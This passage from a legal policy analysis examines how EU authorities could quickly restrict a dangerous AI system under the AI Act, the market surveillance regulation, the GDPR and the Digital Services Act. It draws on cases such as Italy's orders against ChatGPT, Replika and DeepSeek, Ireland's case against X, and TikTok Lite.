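Much therefore depends on whether the Office has enough staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the Office's new powers, provided that it had the resources, and warned that "one bottleneck should not replace another". The Digital Omnibus requires adequate resources for the Office and lets it recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but neither provision guarantees that trained investigators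 will be available on the day of an emergency.

Central control is better for a danger that affects the whole EU, because 27 national authorities would struggle to agree on one response within days. It is worse for a harm confined to one country, which the AI Office may consider minor. Allowing national authorities to restrict an application until the Office replied would have covered such cases with few drawbacks. Without that power, they have to turn to other laws. The most promising is data protection law, which Italy's regulator used in 2023 to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month.

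## National orders against AI systems

National authorities still supervise the applications that companies build on someone else's model, along with AI in areas such as banking and medical devices. Article 79 of the AI Act lets them order a dangerous system off their own market, and a safeguard procedure can extend the ban to the rest of the EU. A prepared authority could use this power within days, but only about ten of the 27 member states clearly have an authority in place. The best-known national orders against chatbots came from data protection regulators.

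### From a complaint to a national ban

Suppose a small company in Cologne sells an app that turns ordinary photos of people into nude images, using an image model licensed from another firm. The responsible authority would be Germany's Federal Network Agency, which took on the job under a law in force since 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The EU's ban on such apps has applied since 2 December. If the company ignored the agency, and the agency gave it as much time as the rules provide, the case might go like this:

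| Date | Step | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January 2027 | After complaints, the agency starts to evaluate the app | None |
| 20 January | It finds a breach and tells the company that it plans to order a withdrawal | At least 10 working days to be heard |
| 4 February | It orders the company to withdraw the app | At most 15 working days to comply |
| 26 February | It bans the app in Germany and notifies the Commission and the other member states | "Without undue delay" |
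| 30 March | Last day for objections | 30 days from the notification |
| 27 April | Last day for the Commission to rule, if anyone has objected | 60 days from the notification |

(The thirtieth day for objections is Easter Sunday, so the deadline moves to the Tuesday.)

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the agency needs "sufficient reason" to consider the app a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights before it can begin. A few complaints with sample images would surely be enough. The European Commission explains that anyone can complain to a national authority about an AI system.

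The agency must then evaluate whether the app complies with all the Act's requirements. This may not take long for this app. The European Commission's *Article 74* lets authorities use some of their inspection and sampling powers remotely, so an official could subscribe under a false name and upload a test photo. A subtler breach, such as a companion app manipulating its users, might take months to prove.

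Because the app threatens fundamental rights, the agency must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights and cooperate fully with them. The Commission lists 20 such bodies in Germany, according to the Future of Life Institute. They have no veto, but if several of them had relevant expertise, consulting them could easily take longer than testing the app.

Once the agency finds a breach, it must order the company to correct the app, withdraw it or recall it. The order can go to any "operator", a term that also covers importers, distributors and deployers. This is useful if the developer is outside the EU and ignores the agency's letters.

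The 15 working days are a maximum, and the right to be heard has the same exception for urgent cases as it does for models. If the app were spreading through schools, the agency could test it on Monday, skip the hearing and give the company until Tuesday evening to withdraw it. A national ban could follow on Wednesday. But Article 79 still requires the agency to evaluate the app, find a breach and give the company time to act, even if only a day, before banning it.

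If the company does not take adequate action in time, the agency must impose provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the app in Germany, withdraw it from the German market or recall it. The company must correct the problem for every copy of the app it has supplied in the EU, but the agency can enforce its ban only in Germany.

The agency's notification must identify the app, where it came from, the alleged breach, the risk, and the nature and duration of the German measures. It must also include the company's arguments. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* asks the agency to indicate whether the case involves any of four problems:

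- a banned practice
- a high-risk system that fails the Act's requirements
- shortcomings in the technical standards that the system followed
- a breach of the transparency rules

Like the AI Office, national authorities will mostly have to rely on the bans and the transparency rules until December 2027. The procedure covers a transparency breach only if the system also presents a risk. A companion app that let a vulnerable teenager believe they were talking to a person might qualify, but a shopping chatbot that fails to tell people it is an AI probably would not.

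The later start of the high-risk rules also limits the evidence that authorities can demand. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems. They can obtain source code only if other methods have failed or proved insufficient and they need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. In an emergency, a company could try to use these conditions to delay a request for code.

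### Objections and the Commission's ruling

The German ban applies from the day the agency imposes it. The agency does not need the Commission's approval, and an objection from another country does not suspend the ban. Germany would have to lift it only if the Commission ruled it unjustified or a German court overturned it, though the agency could also choose to lift it.

The other national authorities and the Commission normally have three months from the notification to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans, as this app does. If nobody objects, the measure is "deemed justified", and the other authorities must make sure appropriate restrictions apply on their own markets without undue delay. A German ban can therefore spread to the rest of the EU without the Commission taking a decision.

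If an authority objects, or the Commission considers the ban contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the German agency and the company and evaluates the measure. Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* gives the Commission six months to rule, or 60 days for a banned practice. Both periods run from the German notification, so an objection on 30 March would leave the Commission only four weeks. If the Commission found the ban justified, every member state would have to restrict the app; otherwise, Germany would have to withdraw the ban.

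A transparency case would take much longer. If the notification came on the same day, 26 February, other authorities could object until 26 May and the Commission could take until 26 August to rule. The system would be off the German market for that whole period, but people in France might be able to use it throughout the summer.

Article 81 does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. Under the EU's medical devices law, by contrast, a national measure against a device counts as justified if the Commission has not ruled on it within eight months. Under the AI Act, a late ruling would leave the app banned in Germany but not necessarily anywhere else.

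Other countries do not have to wait for the procedure to end. The French authority could evaluate the app itself and issue its own order. Article 11 of the market surveillance regulation should make this quicker. Once an authority in one member state has decided that a product is non-compliant, authorities in other member states must presume that it is, unless their own investigation leads them to the opposite conclusion. The company could reply that this presumption applies "without prejudice" to safeguard procedures, so France should wait for the Commission. This argument seems weak, because Article 79 requires authorities to report any measures of their own while the objection period is running.

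The company can also challenge the ban in the German courts. A challenge there generally suspends an administrative order unless a statute provides otherwise or the authority has ordered immediate enforcement. In an urgent case, the agency would need to check this before issuing the ban. Otherwise, the company might get its app back on sale just by filing a challenge.

### Dangerous systems that comply with the Act

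An authority can issue an order under Article 79 only if it finds a breach, but Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Suppose a city uses AI to decide which emergency calls to answer first. The system has passed every required test, but it turns out to give low priority to callers with slurred speech, some of whom are having a stroke. After consulting the relevant fundamental rights body, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk.

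The text in Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* differs from Article 79 in several ways:

| | Article 79 | Article 82 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | Any AI system that presents a risk and breaks the Act | High-risk systems that comply with the Act |
| Time to comply | At most 15 working days | Set by the authority, with no maximum |
| Commission's review | Only after an objection, or if it considers the measure unlawful | Always |
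| Deadline for the Commission | 6 months or 60 days | None |

Article 82 refers to "all appropriate measures", which should include withdrawal if nothing milder would work. The operator of the emergency-call system might instead send every call with slurred speech straight to a human. The member state must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then decides whether the national measure is justified and may propose a different one. The article does not oblige other member states to copy a justified measure.

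Article 82 and two related powers are of little use until the high-risk rules apply. Article 80 covers providers that wrongly classify a system as not high-risk, and Article 83 covers formal faults in high-risk systems, such as a missing CE marking (the label that declares a product compliant with EU law). Both can lead to a system leaving the market, but a missing label is unlikely to cause an emergency.

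Under Article 74, if the EU's law on a product already contains an equivalent safeguard procedure, that procedure replaces Articles 79 to 83 for AI connected with the product. An authority that wanted to stop an AI tool for reading heart scans would therefore normally use the medical devices law.

### Serious risks and rapid alerts

Under Article 19 of the market surveillance regulation (Regulation 2019/1020), authorities must also prohibit the supply of a product that presents a serious risk, or have it withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate the risk. A risk is serious if the probability and severity of harm together require rapid intervention, even if the effects are not immediate. Authorities must use a risk assessment to decide whether a product presents a serious risk, and cannot conclude that it does merely because a safer product exists.

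Article 74 of the AI Act applies the Market Surveillance Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 to AI systems. Article 19 of that regulation suits urgent cases because a national authority does not first have to give the company up to 15 working days to fix the problem. It also depends on how dangerous the system is, whether or not the system breaks the AI Act. For example, a chemistry assistant built on a licensed model might guide users through making a nerve agent. Like a general chatbot that did the same, it might fall outside every rule that Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act depend on, and Article 19 would then be the authority's best option.

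The company could object that the AI Act has its own procedures for risky systems. The market surveillance regulation does not apply where a more specific EU law contains provisions with the same objective, and Articles 79 and 82 of the Act are arguably such provisions. The authority could best answer that neither article deals specifically with risks that need rapid intervention. Article 74 also refers to high-risk AI systems that "present a serious risk" in several countries, for which national authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations. This suggests that the legislators expected the concept of serious risk to apply to AI. The authority's argument seems stronger, but the authority would be safer if it also cited a breach of the Act, if there was one.

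If the reasons for an Article 19 measure, or its effects, extend beyond one country, Article 20 requires the authority to notify the Commission immediately through the EU's rapid alert system, Safety Gate. The authority must do so even if it only intends to take the measure. It must also report any voluntary action by the company. National authorities already use Safety Gate for dangerous cosmetics, toys and electrical goods, and it carried more than 4,000 alerts in 2024.

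An alert gives authorities in other countries information about what to look for, and each then decides what to do on its own market. It does not ban the product there. In an emergency, an alert could be much more useful than the safeguard procedure, since testing of the chemistry assistant could start in Madrid the same afternoon, provided an authority there had the power and staff to do it.

### How many countries are ready?

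Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing their authorities. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities, and six had appointed no authority.

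Germany's law of July brings the total to ten. Spain is arguably an eleventh, because it has a market surveillance authority and lacks only the notifying authority, which plays no part in removing a dangerous system from the market. Other countries may have caught up since June, and Poland's lower house had already passed its law by then. "At least ten" is a reasonable estimate of how many countries have an authority in place in late 2026, but it is a poor guide to how many could handle a crisis.

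Denmark, one of the nine, shows why. When the transparency rules took effect in August 2026, its government had still not decided who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council complained that people who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to report it. Danish authorities could probably still act against a banned nudification app, because a 2025 law had already appointed authorities for the first parts of the Act.

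*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a more encouraging figure of 41 market surveillance authorities in September 2026. But this figure counts individual bodies, not countries, and Ireland alone has appointed 15. The survey also covers three countries outside the EU. It lists Austria and Belgium among the countries with a central AI regulator, although the Future of Life Institute had found in June that neither had formally appointed one.

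A financial supervisor probably understands a credit-scoring tool better than a new AI agency would, so having many authorities is not necessarily a problem. In an emergency, though, someone has to establish quickly which of 15 bodies is in charge, and a system that causes harm in several sectors could fall under more than one.

Some authorities have evidently started work. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices at the AI Board's November meeting. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) notes that effective enforcement also depends on whether the authorities have enough resources.

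The gaps also weaken the safeguard procedure. Even if nobody objected to Germany's ban on the nudification app, a country without an authority would have no one to extend the ban to its own market. The Commission can take such a country to court for failing to appoint an authority, but these cases usually take years.

### Italy's orders against chatbots

Even before the AI Act, data protection regulators in every member state could restrict AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets them temporarily or permanently limit a company's processing of personal data, or ban it. A chatbot can hardly operate without processing its users' data, so such an order can work much like a withdrawal.

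Italy's regulator, the Garante, used this power on 2 February 2023 against Replika, an app whose AI characters act as friends or romantic partners. Replika did not check users' ages, and the Garante was concerned that the app gave sexual replies to children. It ordered Luka, the US company behind the app, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. In June the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka added protections such as an age gate. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

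On 30 March 2023, eight weeks after its order against Replika, the Garante ordered OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug in ChatGPT had exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante mentioned the leak, but it objected mainly that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. To save time, the Garante's president signed the order alone and the other members approved it afterwards.

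OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On 11 April the Garante set out what the company would have to change, including its privacy notice and its age checks, and the service returned on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI challenged in court.

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante disagreed, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

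In October 2025 the Garante used the same power against Clothoff, a nudification app run by a company in the British Virgin Islands. This was more than a year before the AI Act's ban on such apps took effect.

### Ireland's case against X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission acted against the training of a model rather than a finished application. In May 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In early August the regulator asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit that use of the posts. It was the first time the regulator had used this power as the lead EU regulator for a company.

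On 8 August X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The court closed the case on 4 September, without having to rule, after X made that promise permanent. The case moved quickly once it reached court, but X had already been using the posts for about three months. Grok stayed on the market under the agreement because the regulator was trying to protect the people who had written the posts.

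The Irish regulator also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board said in a December 2024 opinion that a regulator might even order a company to erase a model it had developed with unlawfully processed data, if this was proportionate. National regulators may therefore have a power over general-purpose models under the GDPR that they lack under the AI Act.

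### The GDPR's three-month limit

Italy could act alone because Luka, OpenAI and DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU when it issued its orders. The regulator in the member state where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, and other national regulators normally have to work with it. The Irish regulator therefore handled the case against X, whose EU company is in Dublin.

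In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 of the GDPR allows a regulator that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights to take provisional measures on its own territory without first going through the lead regulator. The regulator must promptly explain its reasons to the other regulators concerned, the Board and the European Commission. The measures can last at most three months, and Article 66 does not provide for an extension.

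To keep a restriction in place for longer, the regulator can ask the Board for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. The Board decides by simple majority within two weeks, but in practice it has to assemble the file first. The procedure ended differently in two cases against Meta, which was called Facebook at the time of the first.

In May 2021 the regulator in Hamburg barred Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The European Data Protection Board was not convinced that final measures were urgent, so the order lapsed after three months. In July 2023 Norway, which also applies the GDPR, temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertising based on users' behaviour. That autumn the Board agreed that the matter was urgent and instructed the Irish regulator to ban the practice across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

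If the Garante wanted to stop ChatGPT today, it would probably have to use Article 66 of the GDPR, because OpenAI has served European users through an Irish company since February 2024. It could still act within days, but the order would end after three months unless the Board or the Irish regulator took over. Article 79 of the AI Act, by contrast, sets no time limit on provisional measures.

### Why these orders were fast, and what they cannot cover

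The Garante was quick partly because it had the staff and was used to exercising its powers. The evidence was also easy to find. Anyone could read DeepSeek's privacy policy or see that Replika did not ask for a user's age, whereas testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid takes specialised methods. The GDPR also let the Garante stop the processing immediately and investigate in detail later, which Article 79 of the AI Act does not allow.

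A data protection order requires at least preliminary evidence that the company is processing personal data unlawfully. For example, the company may lack a legal basis for using the data or fail to protect children. The Replika and DeepSeek cases show that a data leak is not necessary.

Many AI emergencies would not involve a breach of the GDPR. If a chatbot with no apparent privacy faults explained how to make a nerve agent, the GDPR would give a regulator little reason to intervene, even though the chatbot processed personal data with every message. The regulator could look for an unrelated privacy fault, but a court might well find it disproportionate to shut down the whole service over a badly worded privacy notice.

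Such an order might not last long. ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI changed its privacy information, user data controls and age checks. Those changes would not have reduced the underlying model's ability to explain how to make a nerve agent.

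## The Digital Services Act's crisis response mechanism

Data protection law lets a regulator stop a chatbot quickly, but only because of how the chatbot handles personal data. Under Article 36 of the DSA, the Commission can require the largest online platforms and search engines to help contain a crisis, even if no one has broken a rule. In August 2026, it added ChatGPT to the list of these services. But each company chooses its own measures, so the Commission cannot use Article 36 to order a model, or even a chatbot, off the market. The DSA's interim measures and court-ordered blocking are more forceful, but both require an infringement.

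### Which AI services the mechanism covers

Article 36 applies only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT had been designated as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to be designated and is one of 28 designated services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. No other stand-alone chatbot appears to have been designated by early December.

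Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the extra obligations for the largest services start four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, which means January 2027 for ChatGPT. Article 36 is in the same section of the law, so the Commission probably cannot use it against ChatGPT in December 2026. The Commission could argue that the delay covers only obligations and not its power under Article 36, but this argument looks weak because a crisis decision would impose obligations under that section.

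It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations with ChatGPT never involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from the rest of the service. Its designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging.

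If a user asked ChatGPT how to treat an infection and it answered without searching the web, OpenAI could therefore argue that the answer fell outside the designated service. The Commission could reply that it classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the service responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web" (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026), which suggests that other answers count too. It could also cite the DSA's requirement that companies assess risks from their service's "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think could include the chat function. The same model produces both kinds of answer, so it would be odd for the law to treat them very differently in a crisis.

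The Commission can already use Article 36 for AI features inside services it has designated, such as Grok on X or the AI-written summaries in Google Search. The AI Office also supervises these features under the AI Act. Google's separate Gemini app has not been designated, so the mechanism can cover a model in one product but not in another. The mechanism also does not cover access to a model through an API, since an API that a business builds on is neither a platform nor a search engine.

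### What counts as a crisis

Article 36 defines a crisis as "extraordinary circumstances" that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or significant parts of it. The preamble's examples include armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics.

Suppose a new virus is spreading through several member states. Fraudsters fill the web with pages that recommend a toxic home remedy, and ChatGPT starts repeating the advice. This would be a clear case for the crisis response mechanism, because the outbreak is extraordinary, it threatens public health, and ChatGPT, as a search engine, is making the threat worse.

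It is less clear whether the AI service itself can be the extraordinary circumstance, for example if criminals used a chatbot to plan attacks on hospitals' computer systems when there was no war or epidemic. The drafters evidently had outside events in mind, but the definition does not require one. The test is whether there is a serious threat, and the Commission can then consider whether a service contributes to it. A wave of attacks on hospitals should qualify even if the chatbot made it possible.

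DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* notes that the definition of a crisis covers threats and that the preamble mentions "emerging conflicts". The Commission could therefore act after a credible warning, before any harm has occurred.

Election interference is harder to fit into the definition of a crisis. The DSA requires the largest services to assess risks to electoral processes every year, but Article 36 mentions only public security and public health. The Commission would have to show that the interference threatened public security, which is plausible for a foreign state's campaign but much less so for a candidate's supporters sharing deepfakes.

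### The Board's recommendation

The Commission can start the mechanism only if the Board for Digital Services recommends it. Each member state has one vote on the Board, which decides by simple majority, so fourteen votes are enough even if all 27 member states take part. The Commission chairs the Board but has no vote.

Article 62 of the DSA requires the Board to vote on a crisis recommendation within 48 hours of a request from its chair. Since the Commission is the chair, it can make that request itself. By comparison, the AI Act sets no deadline for consulting the AI Board before an evaluation.

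The Board could vote against recommending action. Its members come from the national regulators of online services, and some would probably hesitate to call something a crisis if it had affected only a few countries or if the evidence came from confidential tests of a model. If the Board did recommend action, the Commission would have to take "utmost account" of the recommendation but could still decide not to act.

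### What the Commission can require

The Commission then adopts a decision addressed to one or more companies. It can require them to do any or all of the following:

- assess whether their service contributes significantly to the threat, or is likely to
- identify and apply measures to prevent, eliminate or limit that contribution
- report to the Commission on the assessment and the measures, by a fixed date or at regular intervals

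The requirements must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the decision must give the company a reasonable period to put its measures in place. The Commission sets that period according to how urgent the measures are and how long they take to prepare, so it can be short. The Commission must publish the decision, which makes the company's involvement public.

Article 36 refers to the measures that the largest services already use to reduce risks. These measures include changing a service's features, adapting its algorithms, moderating content faster and showing users more information. In the virus example, OpenAI could put official health advice above any answer about the disease, block the names of the ingredients, or switch off medical answers.

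OpenAI would choose between these options, since Article 36(5) leaves the choice of specific measures to the company. The Commission could discuss the choice with OpenAI and monitor the results. If it found the measures ineffective or disproportionate, it could consult the Board and adopt a second decision requiring OpenAI to review them. But Article 36(5) applies to this second decision too, so OpenAI would still choose what to do after the review. The DSA Observatory notes that a company could technically carry out the review and keep the same measures, but the Observatory expects the Commission to influence the choice behind the scenes.

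The Commission might try to get around this by rejecting every measure except a complete shutdown. If only a shutdown could limit the threat, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had failed to apply an "effective" measure by choosing anything else. This argument might work if the facts were extremely clear. In most cases, though, OpenAI could point to a filter or warning that reduced the danger, and the law requires it only to "prevent, eliminate or limit" its contribution to the threat.

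Even if a company chose the most drastic measure, it would only switch off its own designated service, so withdrawing the underlying model would still require action under the AI Act.

### Three months, or possibly longer

The required actions can last at most three months. On the Board's recommendation, the Commission can extend this period by up to three more months. Article 36 does not specify whether it can do so more than once. The safer reading is that six months is the limit, because a limit the Commission could renew indefinitely would do little to restrain it. If the crisis lasted longer, the Commission might be able to ask the Board to recommend a new decision, but a court would probably look closely at whether the circumstances were still extraordinary.

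During the crisis, the Commission must report to the Board at least once a month, and it can revoke a decision early only on the Board's recommendation. The Commission must also report to the European Parliament and the Council every year after adopting a crisis decision, and three months after the crisis ends.

### If a company does too little

A company that ignores a crisis decision could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The DSA lists failure to comply with an interim measure or a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine, but does not do the same for a crisis decision. Refusing to carry one out would presumably still infringe Article 36.

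Before imposing the fine, the Commission would have to send the company preliminary findings, allow at least 14 days for a response, and adopt a decision establishing the infringement. The Board for Digital Services would also give its views. The Commission could not impose daily penalties in the meantime, because the DSA allows them for breach of a crisis decision only after the infringement decision has been adopted.

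In practice this could take much longer than the crisis measures last. The Commission issued its first decision establishing a breach of the DSA on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, almost two years after opening the case. A refusal to do anything would be much easier to prove than the breaches in that case, which concerned matters such as misleading account verification. But a company that adopted a weak measure and defended it as proportionate could probably hold out until a three-month decision expired.

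### The ban on RT and Sputnik

The Commission's original DSA proposal, from December 2020, contained voluntary crisis protocols but no binding crisis mechanism. The negotiators added the mechanism in March 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. By then the EU had already used a different law to remove two Russian state media outlets, RT and Sputnik, from screens and platforms:

| Date in 2022 | Event |
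| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Russia begins its full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| 27 February | Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announces a ban on RT and Sputnik |
| 1 March | The Council adopts the ban |
| 2 March | The ban takes effect |

The EU thus had a binding ban in place six days after the invasion and three days after the announcement. The ban was also far more specific than anything Article 36 allows. It prohibited companies from broadcasting the listed channels or helping others to do so, and covered cable, satellite, internet providers and video-sharing platforms. RT France challenged the ban on 8 March. On 30 March the president of the General Court refused to suspend it, and the court dismissed the case in July.

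The Council could move this fast because it was imposing sanctions, which are part of foreign policy. The underlying decision needs the agreement of every member state, but it does not require a prior evaluation, hearing or infringement. In February 2022 the governments agreed unusually quickly because they faced a war on their border.

In principle, the Council could use sanctions to keep out a model that a hostile government was using against the EU. But sanctions must serve a foreign policy aim, so they would be poorly suited to an accident at an American or French AI company. Still, the ban shows that the EU can order a service off the market within a week when the facts are public and the governments agree.

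### What civil society groups objected to

In April 2022, 38 civil society organisations published a statement against the proposed mechanism. According to DSA Observatory, their main concerns were that the draft would have let the Commission declare an EU-wide emergency on its own, that it defined a crisis vaguely, and that it set no time limit, so crisis measures could have continued for years. The groups feared that the Commission could restrict what millions of people read and published until someone challenged it in court.

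The legislators changed two of these points. The Commission now needs the Board's recommendation, and crisis measures have a time limit. The final text also requires the Commission to publish its decisions and requires companies to consider fundamental rights when choosing their measures.

The definition is still broad. DSA Observatory argues that words such as "serious threat" set a low threshold at a time when crises overlap and make each other worse, and that the mechanism could stop being exceptional. It also asks who decides what counts as reliable information if platforms are supposed to promote it. This second concern is stronger for chatbots. A social network can show a government's advice beside other posts, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, so a measure that changes this answer may leave the user with nothing to compare it with.

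The feared frequent use of the mechanism has not happened so far. The Commission must publish any decision under Article 36, and it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. It could not have used the mechanism during the DSA's first months, because the Board for Digital Services did not exist until February 2024. Since then it has relied on its ordinary powers. In December 2024, amid reports that Russia had used TikTok to influence Romania's presidential election, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data and opened ordinary proceedings 12 days later.

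A first case would take longer because there is no precedent. Officials would have to decide how much evidence the Board needs and how detailed a decision can be while still leaving the choice of measures to the company.

### Voluntary crisis protocols

Article 48 allows the Commission and companies to prepare for a crisis by drawing up voluntary protocols. The Board can recommend that the Commission start work on a protocol, and the Commission then encourages the largest services, and smaller ones where appropriate, to help write and test it. A protocol could have companies display official information prominently, name a contact person, or move more staff to content moderation.

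The protocol should also set out when it applies, what each participant does, how long the measures last and how to protect fundamental rights. If OpenAI and the Commission had already agreed, for example, whom to call and which health authority's advice to display, OpenAI could act on the toxic remedy within hours and the Commission might not need a decision under Article 36.

Joining a crisis protocol is voluntary, and if a protocol does not work, the Commission can only request that the participants revise it. However, the largest services undergo yearly independent audits that check whether they have kept their commitments under these protocols. DSA Observatory notes that breaking a commitment could also count against a company when the Commission assesses whether the company has adequately reduced its risks.

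In November 2025 the Commission also announced a newer protocol, the DSA incidents and crisis protocol, as part of its European Democracy Shield, a plan to protect elections and public debate from foreign interference. Jahangir (2025) explains in *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* that the protocol is meant to help EU and national authorities coordinate faster during serious incidents such as election interference or cross-border disinformation. The Commission is preparing it with the Board for Digital Services, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

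The plan was still unfinished a year later, when the European Board for Digital Services (2026) discussed its development at a meeting on 19 November 2026. It seems to be mainly about manipulated information, so it may not help much if the danger is what a model enables people to do. But a tested list of contacts at 27 national regulators and the largest services would be valuable in almost any emergency.

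### Interim measures and the TikTok Lite case

The Commission has a stronger option under Article 70, which lets it order interim measures where there is a prima facie infringement of the DSA and an urgent risk of serious damage to a service's users. The order must be part of proceedings that could end in a finding of non-compliance. It applies for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. The Commission can specify the measure itself and does not need the Board's recommendation.

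TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the TikTok app that launched in France and Spain in April 2024, is the best example of how fast this can work. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that the programme was addictive, especially for children.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
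| --- | --- |
| Wednesday 17 April | The Commission gives TikTok 24 hours to provide its risk assessment of the new app |
| Thursday 18 April | The deadline passes and TikTok has not provided it |
| Monday 22 April | The Commission opens proceedings, demands the assessment by the next day, and announces that it intends to suspend the rewards programme in the EU |
| Wednesday 24 April | On the last day for its arguments against a suspension, TikTok suspends the programme itself |
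| Monday 5 August | The Commission makes binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently |

The programme stopped a week after the Commission's first request and two days after the Commission threatened an order, so no order was needed. The case took another 103 days to close, but users were not exposed to the programme during that time.

The DSA requires the largest services to assess risks before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not done so before launching TikTok Lite's rewards programme, and it could check by asking for the risk assessment. This made the case easy in one important respect, because the Commission did not have to prove that the programme had made anyone addicted.

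The Commission could take the same approach to AI features. In January 2026 it opened proceedings against X over sexualised images that users had made with Grok. It again suspected, among other things, that the company had not assessed the risks before launch, and it warned that it might order interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes. From January 2027, OpenAI will also need to assess the risks of a major new feature in ChatGPT before releasing it. If it released an agent that could make purchases and could not produce a risk assessment, the Commission could follow almost the same timetable as it did with TikTok Lite.

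Article 70 would be much harder to use if OpenAI had done a careful assessment but missed something. The Commission would then have to argue that the company's measures were inadequate, which takes longer to investigate. The damage must also threaten the service's users. The toxic remedy would meet this condition, because the people who ask ChatGPT about it are the ones who might drink it. An attack on a hospital would mostly harm people who had never used the chatbot, so the Commission would need to stretch the wording.

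Article 70 does not list the measures the Commission can order. Suspending one feature is clearly possible, as the TikTok Lite case suggests. Suspending a whole service is more doubtful, because the DSA has a separate procedure for cutting off access, which involves a court and many safeguards. A company could argue that the Commission is not allowed to use an interim order to achieve the same result. The Commission would answer that the separate procedure is for companies that refuse to obey, whereas an interim order tells the company itself to stop. That answer is reasonable, but I expect a court would accept a suspension of the whole service only if a narrower measure would clearly fail.

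The Digital Services Act expressly allows the Commission to fine a company for ignoring an interim order, and the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover or income. The AI Act's procedural regulation provides for neither fines nor daily penalties when a company ignores interim measures ordered under it.

### Blocking a service through the courts

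The DSA's last resort is to block access to a service temporarily. For the largest services, the Commission starts the procedure under Article 82, and a national regulator and a court complete it under Article 51(3).

The Commission can turn to the national regulator only after it has exhausted its other DSA powers to end an infringement. The infringement must be continuing and causing serious harm that no other EU or national law can prevent. The Commission must also first give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. For ChatGPT, the regulator would be Ireland's, because OpenAI serves its EU users through an Irish company.

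The regulator then requires the company's management to adopt an action plan. If the plan fails, the regulator can ask a court to restrict access, but only if the infringement also involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The restriction lasts four weeks, and the court can allow the regulator to extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions set by the court.

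Unlike every other power in the DSA, a court order can work without the company's cooperation. Under the law, the request should identify its "intended addressee or addressees", who have their own right to take part, separate from the company's. This suggests that a court could order internet providers to block a service whose owner ignores EU law.

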